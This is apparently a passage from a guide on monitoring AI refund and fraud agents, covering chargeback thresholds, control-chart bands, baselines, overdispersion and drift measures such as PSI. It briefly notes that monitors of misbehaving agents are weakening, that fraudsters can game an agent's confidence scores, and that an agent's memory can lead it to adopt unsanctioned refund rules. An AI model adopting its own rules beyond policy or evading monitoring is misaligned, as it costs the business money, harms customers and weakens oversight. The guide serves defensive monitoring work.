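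Visa also monitors acquirers, the banks and processors that handle merchants' card payments. It classes an acquirer as "above standard" when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and as "excessive" at 0.7%. An acquirer therefore has a reason to press a merchant whose ratio is 1%, even though that merchant is within its own limit.

TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, a payment processor's guide, lists a charge of $8 per disputed payment for a merchant classed as excessive. Mastercard's penalties for excessive fraud increase the longer a merchant stays above the threshold. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* lists no charge for the first month, $500 for the second and $100,000 from the nineteenth onward.

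The fraud agent misses 40 frauds a day. If each leads to both a fraud report and a dispute, there are 2,400 reports and disputes in a month of almost 3 million settled payments, or 0.08%. The agent would have to miss about 740 frauds a day to reach Visa's 1.5% threshold, so a company that relied on that threshold as its alarm would learn of a problem far too late. The ratio also excludes honest payments that the agent blocks. A merchant close to the limit can therefore improve its ratio by blocking more customers, which is one reason to have a separate cap on blocks.

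The refund agent can raise the ratio by being too strict. It refuses about 18,000 requests a month, and a refused customer may dispute the payment. If the retailer settles 300,000 remote Visa payments a month, the 1.5% threshold is 4,500 disputes, equal to a quarter of the refused requests. At that point the charge would be $36,000 a month. Tight daily refund limits carry the same risk if customers tire of waiting for a review.

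The ratio also reacts slowly, because customers may dispute a December purchase in February. By then sales may have dropped, so the ratio can rise even if the agent is working as before.

### Errors that stay within every limit

A limit stops only what exceeds it. With a limit of $75,000 a day, the refund agent could approve 93% of requests instead of 70% and still pay out only $74,400. It would be making 460 extra refunds a day, nearly all of them wrong, and each could be an ordinary amount to a different customer. (Abusers who learn where the limits are can keep their own claims below them.)

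An agent that keeps notes on past cases can develop such a habit on its own. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents' memories go wrong, staff complain about the time they spend on minor disputes, and the agent proposes to refund any claim under 15 to 20 yuan (roughly $2 to $3) without investigation. If a similar rule led the refund agent to make 30 more wrong refunds a day at $10 each, the daily total would rise by $300, or about 0.5%, and the company would lose about $110,000 over a year.

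Memory can also make an agent too harsh. In another of the benchmark's scenarios, the agent acts on a claim from an online forum and automatically declines certain refund requests from customers who have returned more than 15% of their orders. This would not trigger any limit on payouts, because the agent pays out less than before.

With a daily limit of $75,000, the worst loss from the failure that the limit was designed to contain is $171,000. The refund agent's errors on normal days cost more, about $409,000 over a year.

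## Choosing measures, a baseline and tolerance bands

Errors that never reach a fixed limit can still show up in an agent's daily figures. To find them, a company chooses what to measure, uses a baseline to work out what is normal, and decides how far each measure may move before someone investigates.

### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what can go wrong with the two agents, and each has a blind spot.

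| Measure | What a change may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate or flag rate | The agent has become more lenient or stricter, or the cases have changed | Bad approvals that replace good ones |
| Average amount | Overpayment at a steady approval rate | Extra refunds of ordinary size |
| Human overrides | Staff disagree with the agent on the cases they see | Every case the agent settles alone |
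| Appeals | Wrongful refusals and blocks | Wrongful approvals and missed fraud |
| Audited errors | Actual mistakes of any kind | Rare mistakes, if the sample is small |
| Tool-call failures | Broken lookups, timeouts, unreadable output | Bad decisions made with working tools |
| Results by customer segment | Harm concentrated on one group | Groups that nobody thought to list |

Approval rates and average refund amounts are available the same day. They are most useful together, because if the agent approves the right refunds but pays too much, only the average changes. If individual refunds have a standard deviation of $30, the average of 1,400 refunds varies by only about 80 cents from day to day, so a rise from $40 to $54 is easy to detect.

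Tool-call failures can explain a change that barely shows in the flag rate. Suppose a payment goes through whenever software cannot read the fraud agent's answer, as with Coinbase's agent, and an update makes 5% of answers unreadable. Flags fall from 1,158 a day to about 1,100, which could easily be chance, while eight more frauds a day get through. The failure rate, however, rises from its normal level close to zero to 5%.

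Override and appeal rates depend on how staff and customers behave, as well as on the agent's decisions. An override rate near zero may mean the agent is right, or that busy staff accept whatever it proposes. Appeals fall if the appeal form becomes hard to find. The share of appeals that staff uphold is a better guide than the number of appeals, because a rise in that share means a larger proportion of appeals are justified.

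An agent's written reasoning is a weak measure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

Aldridge and Krawciw point out that fraudsters can also manipulate a fraud agent's stated confidence, by varying their payments, watching which ones succeed and learning how to get a low fraud score. They suggest monitoring a signal from inside the model instead, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers, and sending unusual cases to a person. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not have access to such a signal.

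### Choosing a baseline

Manufacturers have long used control charts, which plot a measure over time against limits calculated from past data. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies them to groups of AI agents. The limits come from a window of past observations that the operator presumes to be normal. The window can stay fixed, which suits stable behaviour, or roll forward, which suits behaviour that drifts naturally. With a rolling window, however, data from a slow fault can shift the limits and hide the fault, so the examples here use a fixed window.

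The baseline has to be long enough to show how much the measure normally varies. With *n* days of data, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)). That is 24% for ten days, 13% for 30 days and just under 10% for eight weeks. These errors matter because the false alarm rate depends heavily on the width of the band. A band of three standard deviations should give a false alarm about once in 370 days. If the estimate is 24% too low, the band gives one about every six weeks.

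A baseline that is too long may include data from an earlier version of the agent or from a different returns policy. Eight weeks is a reasonable start for the refund agent. It contains eight of each weekday, and the company can extend it as more data arrives.

The day of the week matters when people shop or complain differently at weekends. Suppose the agent normally approves 71% of requests from Monday to Friday and 67.5% at weekends, which averages 70% over the week. If a fault raises Saturday's rate to 71%, that rate would be normal for a Tuesday but high for a Saturday. The company can give weekdays and weekends separate averages and still estimate the spread around those averages from all 56 days, rather than from a handful of Saturdays.

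Seasons are harder to match, because that takes a year of data and few agents stay the same for that long. The company can instead use the seasonal pattern from whoever handled refunds before. If human staff's approval rate was 4 percentage points higher in January than in autumn, because of unwanted gifts, the agent's January band can centre on 74%. This assumes that the agent responds to January's requests much as the staff did, which the company can check with an audit early in the month.

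The company should exclude days with a known fault from the baseline. Suppose a bad update pushed approvals to 85% on three of the 56 days. Including those days would raise the average only from 70% to 70.8%, but it would more than triple the standard deviation, from about 1 point to 3.5. The band would then be too wide to catch most of the problems it is meant to catch. But the company should remove a day only when it knows the cause. If it also removes days that merely look odd, the band will be too narrow and similar days will trigger alarms later.

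Two checks are worth making before the company relies on a baseline. One is to set the band on part of the data and count false alarms on the rest, as Aldridge and Krawciw do in their experiments. With 12 weeks of data, the company could set the band on eight weeks and test it on the other four. The other check is to audit some of the decisions in the baseline, because a drift alarm can't detect errors that were there from the start. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, whose answer on bereavement fares had probably contradicted the airline's policy page since launch.

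### The band for a proportion

The earlier examples used a band on the number of approvals, which works only if the number of requests stays near 2,000. On a day with 3,000 requests, an agent behaving normally approves about 2,100, far above the upper limit of 1,461. A band on the approval rate avoids this false alarm.

To derive it, count each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0. If the agent approves a share *p* of requests, each decision has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent decisions has a variance *n* times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

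standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a 70% approval rate on 2,000 requests a day, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or 1.02 percentage points. Three standard errors on either side of 70% give a band from 66.9% to 73.1%, and chance alone takes the daily rate outside it on about one day in 370.

The band narrows as the number of requests rises. It runs from 65.7% to 74.3% on a quiet day with 1,000 requests, and from 67.5% to 72.5% on a busy day with 3,000, so software should recalculate the limits every day.

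The fraud agent flags 1.16% of 100,000 payments, with a standard error of only 0.034 points, so its band runs from 1.06% to 1.26%, or roughly 1,057 to 1,259 flags. If fraud doubled to 400 cases a day, the agent would flag about 1,316 payments, which is above the band.

### When ordinary days fall outside the band

The formula assumes that decisions are independent and that the underlying rate is the same every day. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (2026) lists fraud indicators among the proportions whose real data often violate the usual assumptions of control charts. This causes overdispersion, meaning the measure varies more than it would by chance alone.

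If the standard deviation of the refund agent's daily approval rate is actually 2.5 points instead of 1.02, the limits, set 3.07 points from the average, are only 1.23 standard deviations away. About one normal day in five would then fall outside the band, and someone would investigate a false alarm more than once a week.

High volume makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard error but not the real variation. If the fraud agent's underlying flag rate varies by a tenth of its value from day to day, about two in five normal days will fall outside the agent's band.

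Some of the extra spread comes from the cases, because promotions, late deliveries and weekends change what customers ask for. Some comes from the agent itself, which tends to read an unclear rule the same way each time. Fifty clerks would read it in different ways, and their differences would partly cancel out.

Suppose 200 of the day's 2,000 requests concern the same delayed shipment, and the agent approves 70% of the others as usual. The day's approval rate is 73% if the agent decides that the delay deserves a refund and 63% if it decides that it doesn't, so this one judgement changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

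If requests arrived in groups of six similar cases and the agent always gave every case in a group the same answer, it would make about 333 independent decisions a day instead of 2,000. The standard error would then be √(0.21/333), or 2.5 percentage points, which matches the spread in this example.

#### Widening the band by the observed spread

Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, introduced the usual remedy in 2002. It keeps the formula for the standard error but multiplies the width of the band by a factor estimated from the data. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter on control charts, sets out the calculation:

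1. Subtract the baseline average from each day's rate and divide by that day's standard error. The result, *z*, is the day's distance from normal in standard errors.
2. Find the difference between each day's *z* and the previous day's, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, a constant that converts the average gap between neighbouring values into a standard deviation.
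4. Multiply the width of the ordinary band by the result.

If the approval rate varied only by chance, the factor would be about 1 and the band would hardly change. With a spread of 2.5 points, the factor is about 2.4, and the refund agent's band becomes 62.5% to 77.5%.

The chapter illustrates the method with 20 weeks of data from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which saw about 280,000 patients a week and dealt with 95.3% of them within four hours. With so many patients, the ordinary band is only about 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside it. Laney's factor for these data is about 10.6, which widens the band to roughly 94.0% to 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall within it.

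This problem can also occur at volumes smaller than a hospital's. In the example from *overdispersion and underdispersion*, a help page for Minitab's statistical software, the ordinary limits are too narrow at about 2,500 observations per point, which is close to the refund agent's daily total.

The factor can also be below 1. If a company adjusts its fraud threshold every day to keep flags near a target, the flag rate varies less than it would by chance, and Laney's method narrows the band. A steady flag rate is then evidence that the adjustment works, but only weak evidence of whether the agent is flagging the right payments.

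#### Removing known causes first

A wider band delays detection. Suppose the spread is 2.5 points and the limits are 62.5% and 77.5%. If the refund agent starts making 28 extra wrong refunds a day, its approval rate rises to 71.4%, and the change takes about 130 days on average to detect. By then, the refunds have cost about $150,000. Even a rise to 75%, or 100 extra refunds a day, takes about six days to detect and costs $25,000.

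Widening the band can also make a fault look normal. If the spread comes from the agent giving whole groups of customers the same wrong answer, a band wide enough to allow for it won't set off an alarm when this happens to the next group. It is better to remove the causes the company can identify and widen the band only for the spread that remains.

The simplest step is to compare weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends. A standard deviation of 2.5 points is a variance of 6.25. The difference between the weekday average of 71% and the weekend average of 67.5% accounts for 2.5 of that variance, leaving 3.75, or a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Limits of three standard deviations can then be 5.8 points from each average instead of 7.5.

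The company can also adjust the approval rate for changes in the mix of requests. Suppose the baseline has 1,500 requests a day about damaged or late parcels, of which the agent approves 65%, and 500 about wrong sizes, of which it approves 85%. The total rate is 70%. A new line of shoes then changes the mix to 1,000 of each, and the total rises to 75% although the agent treats each kind of request as before. If the company applies the new approval rates for each category to the old mix, it still gets 70%. If this adjusted rate moved, the agent's decisions or the cases within each category would have changed. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix has moved.

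Another approach counts how many days fall above the baseline median, which avoids estimating the spread. As *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* explains, the probability of each count is known however the data are distributed. If nothing has changed and days are independent, 16 or more days out of 20 will be above the median only about 0.6% of the time. The count ignores how far above the median each day was, so it is slow to catch a single very bad day.

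### Amber and red bands from probabilities

So far each band has had a single pair of limits. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, rejected a single cut-off when it designed its test for banks' trading models, and its reasoning also applies to AI agents.

Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank's actual trading loss should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts how many times the actual loss was larger, called exceptions, over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* divides the exception counts into three zones. The percentages below compare an accurate model with one whose estimate is too low, so losses exceed it on 3% of days.

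| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off works well. Supervisors would reject more than one accurate model in ten if they rejected every model with five or more exceptions, and would accept more than three-quarters of the inaccurate ones if they waited for ten. In the amber zone between these cut-offs, the supervisor therefore asks the bank for more information before acting. Each further exception also raises the bank's capital requirement, through a multiplier that goes from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red.

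Amber begins at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding in a year. Red begins at the smallest number for which that chance is at least 99.99%. An accurate model has four or fewer exceptions in 89.2% of years and five or fewer in 95.9%, so amber begins at five. An accurate model therefore reaches amber in 10.8% of years, rather than the 5% that the 95% threshold might suggest.

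The same rule works for other sample sizes and error rates. Suppose staff check 250 randomly chosen refunds a month and normally find that five, or 2%, are wrong. Under the rule, amber begins at nine wrong refunds and red at 15. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the monthly check would reach at least amber about two times in three, but red only about one time in 13. A company that acted only on red would probably miss the change for months.

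The refund agent's daily approval rate can move in either direction, so the company might set amber limits that 5% of normal days fall outside and red limits that 0.01% fall outside. With a spread of 2.5 points, amber begins below 65.1% or above 74.9%, and red below 60.3% or above 79.7%. Someone would look at a false amber about every 20 days. A false red should happen about once in 27 years, but that figure is unreliable because real data usually contain more extreme days than the normal curve predicts. The Basel Committee had the same concern about trading losses and allowed for it when it set the capital multipliers.

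The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which contains the original version of the test, states that the test's main assumption is that an exception on one day does not make another more likely. But an agent's bad days can come in runs, for example while a faulty update stays in place. Several ambers in one week may therefore have a single cause, and staff should look for it before treating them as separate evidence.

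### A fault hidden in steady totals

Aldridge and Krawciw built a simulation in which a fraud model starts to treat one group of customers badly while every total stays normal. The simulation has 500 batches of 1,000 payments, and about 4% of payments are fraudulent. Three payments in ten belong to a segment, such as customers in a particular area, that stands in for a protected group. Belonging to the segment is unrelated to fraud.

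The simulated model estimates each payment's probability of fraud. A missed fraud costs 1 unit and a wrongful decline costs 0.1, so the model declines a payment when its estimate exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. After batch 300 the company retrains the model, and the new version wrongly multiplies the segment's estimated odds of fraud by about 3.3 relative to everyone else's. As many companies do after retraining, the company adjusts the model to keep the total decline rate the same.

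That rate stays at 12.5%. Fraud losses rise only slightly, from 0.023 to 0.024 units per payment. But wrongful declines among honest customers rise from 11% to 25% in the segment and fall from 11% to 5% outside it.

#### How the ratio works

Aldridge and Krawciw use a ratio to detect the change without knowing which segment to examine. For each wrong decision the model makes, they divide the cost of the mistake by the gap between the predicted and actual cost of declining the payment.

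When the model declines an honest payment, the mistake costs 0.1. If the model put the probability of fraud at 10%, just over the threshold, the gap is 1.1 × 0.10, or 0.11, and the ratio of cost to gap is 0.91. If it put the probability at 40%, the gap is 0.44 and the ratio is only 0.23. The ratio therefore stays high when a model is unsure, because most of its mistakes are near the threshold, but falls when a model has learned something false and makes confident mistakes. The monitor divides the total cost by the total gap over the latest 20 batches.

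Aldridge and Krawciw set each measure's alarm threshold three standard deviations from its normal average. The ratio fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and crossed its threshold 13 batches after the retrain. The total of the gaps rose by 7% and crossed its threshold after 19 batches. The decline rate, the fraud losses and the total cost of mistakes never triggered an alarm in the remaining 200 batches. The total cost rose by only 3%, because the retrain mostly moved wrongful declines from one group to another and each wrongful decline cost only a tenth as much as a missed fraud.

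After the alarm sounded, the same calculation could show where the problem was. The ratio had fallen from 0.77 to 0.58 within the segment and had risen to 0.87 among other customers.

#### Wider bands in the experiment

The 13 batches come from a single run. Aldridge and Krawciw repeated the simulation with 30 sets of random numbers for each setting and varied the distance of the threshold from normal:

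| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes detected within 200 batches | Average delay when detected | Normal batches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 18 batches | 0.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 35 batches | None |
| 5 | 80% | 83 batches | None |

Raising the alarm threshold from three standard deviations to four doubled the delay, and raising it to five missed one change in five. Aldridge and Krawciw chose three because unfair declines can break the law, which makes a late alarm worse than a few unnecessary investigations. When the retrained model had a weaker bias, which multiplied the segment's odds by about 2.2, detection fell to 83% at three standard deviations, 43% at four and 13% at five. Using the latest 30 batches instead of 20 raised these figures to 93%, 57% and 33%, but caused more false alarms.

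The false-alarm figures are less certain than they look because each setting had only 3,000 normal batches for testing, and each value of the ratio shares 19 of its 20 batches with the one before. The 0.4% amounts to about 13 batches, which could have come from a few short episodes.

#### Comparison with a band on each segment

A simpler monitor that tracks the segment's decline rate would have caught the change sooner, if the company had known which segment to watch. Each batch contains about 300 payments from the segment, so a three-standard-error band on the decline rate runs from about 6.8% to 18.2%. After the retrain, the model declines roughly a quarter of the segment's payments, which would almost certainly set off an alarm in the first batch or two. This monitor also doesn't require data on which payments were fraudulent.

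Watching many segments creates more false alarms. With 20 segments, a three-standard-error band on each would give a false alarm about every 19 batches. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of segments (a Bonferroni correction) restores the original rate and widens each band to about 3.8 standard errors. The upper limit for a segment of this size rises to 19.8%, which is still low enough to catch the change. The ratio is therefore better only for groups the company hasn't listed or has no data on.

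#### The limits of synthetic data

Aldridge and Krawciw present the experiment as an illustration and have not tested the monitor on real payments. The simulated change is sudden and permanent, and they did not try gradual or intermittent changes. They advise companies to repeat the tests on their own records before choosing a threshold.

Fraud is also 20 times as common in the simulation as in the fraud agent's payments, and wrongful declines are 11 times as common. The fraud agent would make far fewer mistakes per 1,000 payments, so the ratio would take many more payments to stabilize.

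A more serious difficulty is that the simulation reveals the true outcome of every payment. Aldridge and Krawciw note that a real monitor would have to wait weeks for chargebacks. But chargebacks reveal only the frauds that the model let through, and the fault in this experiment was almost entirely that the model declined honest payments.

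## Measuring drift in inputs and scores

When the refund agent's approval rate leaves its band, staff need to know whether the agent has changed or the requests have. Measuring input drift helps them find out the same day, because it compares the agent's recent inputs with earlier ones and doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI), which works equally well on outputs such as risk scores.

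### The population stability index

To calculate PSI, a company sorts cases into bins, such as reasons for a refund or ranges of payment size. It then compares each bin's share of current cases with its share in the baseline and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

The two factors always have the same sign, so a bin adds to the total whether it grows or shrinks. The total is zero when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

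Suppose half of the refund requests come through the company's app and half through its website, and then the app's share rises to 72%. The app adds 0.22 × ln(0.72/0.50), or 0.080, to the PSI, and the website adds −0.22 × ln(0.28/0.50), or 0.128, for a total of about 0.21. In the earlier example, the new line of shoes changed the mix of requests from 75/25 to 50/50, which gives a PSI of 0.27.

Calculating PSI on scores can reveal a change that the flag rate misses. Suppose the fraud agent rates 20% of payments at risk level 2, 8.84% at level 3 and 1.16% at the levels it flags, and after an update a quarter of the level 2 payments move to level 3. The flag rate stays at 1.16%, but the PSI of the risk levels is about 0.04, far more than chance would produce with 100,000 payments. If the inputs haven't changed, the update is the most likely cause. Monitoring only the scores is risky, however,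 because the effects of input changes can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how one characteristic of a bank's applicants can push predicted risk up while another pushes it down, leaving the average unchanged.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and usual cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Lenders wanted to know whether current applicants still resembled those on whom they had built their scorecards, which turn facts about an applicant into points. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and a value above 0.25 could mean rebuilding the scorecard.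 Many monitoring teams now use 0.2 as a single alarm threshold, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls a common industry heuristic.

Nobody derived these numbers from error rates. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people apply them without considering how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Both rates depend heavily on the number of cases.

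### How much PSI chance produces

Two samples from the same population always differ slightly, and PSI turns every difference into a positive number. For small differences, ln(current/baseline) is close to (current − baseline)/baseline, so PSI is roughly the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the bin's share. With *n* current cases and *m* baseline cases, the squared difference in a bin with true share *p* averages *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). Dividing by *p* and adding up over *B* bins gives

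average PSI with no drift ≈ (*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With ten bins, 50 current cases and a very large baseline, this average is 9/50, or 0.18. A company with a cut-off of 0.2 would be close to an alarm on an average day when nothing had changed. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the average is 0.002, and a cut-off of 0.2 is a hundred times that.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the full distribution, which they credit to Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo. Without drift, PSI behaves like a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*). A company can therefore choose how often it will accept a false alarm, look up the corresponding chi-square value *c*, and set

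cut-off = *c* × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

For ten bins, *c* is 16.9 if the company accepts a false alarm on 5% of days and about 25.3 if it accepts one day in 370, the same rate as a band of three standard errors. With a very large baseline, the cut-offs are:

| Cases per day | Average PSI with no drift | Cut-off for 5% of days | Cut-off for one day in 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.13 |
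| 2,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00017 | 0.00025 |

The refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and has an eight-week baseline of 112,000, so it needs a cut-off of about 0.013. These figures assume that cases are independent. If requests arrive in groups of six similar ones, as in the earlier example, the effective number is about 333 a day and the cut-off rises to about 0.08.

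The first row of the table is unreliable. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend the chi-square formula only when each sample has at least 400 cases, every bin has at least five expected cases and no bin is empty. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 cases in ten equal bins with no change in the population, and PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them, compared with the 18.7% the formula predicts. With 100 cases, the simulated rate was 0.9%, compared with a predicted 0.3%.

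For small batches, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need the formula. The company draws thousands of random samples of the day's size from the baseline shares, calculates PSI for each one, and sets the cut-off at the value that only the accepted fraction of results exceeds. Empty bins still make PSI infinite, so the company can merge rare bins or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two. The divergence is somewhat less sensitive than PSI in small samples. When Karasan and Hekimoğlu shifted a distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, the Jensen–Shannon test detected the shift 27% of the time with 200 cases per sample, compared with 32% for PSI. With 1,000 cases, both detected it more than 96% of the time.

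### A segment that triples

At high volume, the customary cut-offs have the opposite problem and can miss changes that matter. Suppose payments to one kind of merchant normally make up 1% of the fraud agent's payments and rise to 3%. That segment adds 0.02 × ln 3, or 0.022, to the PSI, and the rest of the payments add almost nothing. A PSI of 0.02 counts as no change under Lewis's scheme, but these merchants now receive 2,000 more payments a day. If all the extra payments came from thieves testing stolen cards, fraud would be 11 times its usual level.

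The volume-adjusted cut-off of 0.00025 would catch this easily, provided the segment has its own bin. If the company sorts merchants into ten equal groups and the segment is only part of one, that group grows from 10% to just 11.8% and PSI falls to about 0.003. That is still above the adjusted cut-off, but a smaller attack could go undetected. A band on the segment's own share is simpler. The share's standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, so a rise of two points is unmistakable.

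Potgieter and colleagues found a similar failure in anonymised data from a South African lender. In one sample of 10,000 borrowers in 20 risk grades, two grades held 150 and 170 borrowers when each should have held 500. The PSI was 0.106, just inside Lewis's middle category.

### Singh's test of five detectors

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh used about 30,000 records from the Adult Income data set, which comes from a US census and has 14 features, such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh compared a random batch drawn from the same data with the reference data, and repeated the exercise with five random seeds. PSI used ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2.

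It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. From 300 records upward there were no alarms at all. The chi-square formula predicts the same steep fall, but at smaller batches:

| Batch size | Days with an alarm, out of 30 | Predicted for one feature | Predicted if any of 14 features can raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 11 | 29.9 |
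| 100 | 29 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Singh doesn't state how the 14 results combine into one daily alarm. If any single feature can trigger it and the features are independent, the prediction matches the result at 50 records but is much too low for larger batches. The formula's known error in small samples is not big enough to explain that gap.

Rare values probably account for much of it. Some columns in this data set, such as country of birth, have one dominant value and many rare ones. A value with a 1% share is missing from a batch of 100 records 37% of the time. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number to avoid an infinite result. If it uses 0.01%, the missing value alone adds 0.046 to PSI, compared with the average contribution of 0.01 assumed in the formula. Five such gaps in one feature are enough to trigger an alarm.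 A company with small batches and many rare categories should expect more false alarms than the formula predicts.

The other four detectors raised far fewer alarms at small batch sizes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, explained below, raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. MMD and LSDD, which compare whole records rather than single features, did about as well. The fifth detector, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell current records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often. It gave three false alarms in 30 days with batches of 50 and almost none with batches of 200 or more.

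Detectors that give few false alarms are useful only if they also react to real changes. Singh also gradually raised the recorded ages by up to 20 years over ten days. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected this on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. MMD never detected it. For a shift of only five years, PSI's detection rate was 40%, compared with 30% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but PSI also gave more false alarms.

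Singh's detailed tables list identical counts with and without a Bonferroni correction for the number of features, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms. The study also used only one data set, changed only one feature, and drew every batch from the same records. Real requests vary from day to day for harmless reasons, so a working agent may have false alarms even in large batches, where the study found none.

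### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at high volume

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a numerical measure, such as payment size, without sorting the values into bins. For every amount, it calculates the share of payments at or below that amount in each sample. The distance between the samples is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of baseline payments and 62% of today's are $50 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other amount, the distance is 0.02.

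Chance alone exceeds a distance of about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) only 5% of the time. For the refund agent, that is 3.1 percentage points. For the fraud agent, with 100,000 payments a day and a baseline of 5.6 million, it is 0.4 points. (The test needs values with a natural order. It would work on refund amounts but not on reasons for a refund.)

At such volumes the test detects changes that nobody would act on. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With a sample of 100,000 customers, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a *p*-value of 0.15%.

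*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result for three real sales-forecasting models, monitored at IBM during March 2022. In one data set, with 332,000 cases in each sample, even a distance of 0.0033 was statistically significant. Every test it reported was significant, but forecast accuracy stayed stable throughout, so the study couldn't show whether the test would have warned of a real problem.

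A volume-adjusted PSI cut-off can also flag harmless changes. With 100,000 payments a day, moving one percentage point between two equal bins gives a PSI of 0.0004, which is well above what chance would produce, but the change is probably harmless. It is better to test whether the change exceeds an amount the company has decided to tolerate. Amazon's monitoring service, described in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), takes this approach. It calculates how likely the new data would be if they came from a distribution within a set distance of the baseline.

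Potgieter and colleagues developed a similar method for bins. The company sets the largest change it will tolerate in any one bin, and the method calculates amber and red cut-offs from that tolerance and the number of cases. In six samples of 10,000 borrowers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave red every time, Lewis's cut-offs gave green five times, and the new method gave one green, one amber and four reds. However, the method's recommended tolerance shrinks as the number of cases grows, so small changes in large samples can still trigger alarms. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal grades, the tolerance is only 15 borrowers in a grade of 500. A company would do better to base the tolerance on the harm a change could do, for example two percentage points for an ordinary refund category and a quarter of a point for a segment that thieves favour.

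du Pisanie and colleagues suggest ignoring sample size altogether and measuring the effect size, which is the change in a category's share divided by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is its baseline share. The move from 50% to 50.5% has an effect size of 0.01, far below the 0.1 they propose as a threshold for the average over all categories. But they weight that average by each category's share, so a segment that triples from 1% to 3% barely affects it when there are many other categories.

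### Free text and images

PSI needs categories or numbers, and much of what a refund agent receives is neither. The company can extract fields from each message and calculate PSI on those, which gives a result that staff can understand. The fields might include the reason for the request, the amount requested, the language, the length and whether the customer claims that someone has already promised a refund.

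If a language model extracts this information, its mistakes can make drift look smaller than it is. Suppose the share of messages that claim a prior promise rises from 10% to 20%. If the model recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured share would rise from 13.5% to 22%, and PSI would be 0.05 instead of 0.08. Replacing the extracting model can also create apparent drift, so the company should run the new version on the baseline messages before comparing.

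An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can reveal changes that extracted fields miss because nobody thought to extract the relevant information. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that pools old and new texts and finds the nearest neighbour of each old one. With 1,000 texts in each group and no drift, about half of the old texts should have another old text as their nearest neighbour. A much higher proportion indicates that the new texts differ from the old ones. The test performed about as well as established methods at distinguishing human from machine-written text. Its theory assumes that the texts are independent, so 200 complaints about the same delayed shipment could set it off. The result also doesn't identify what changed, so someone has to read a sample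 of the unusual messages.

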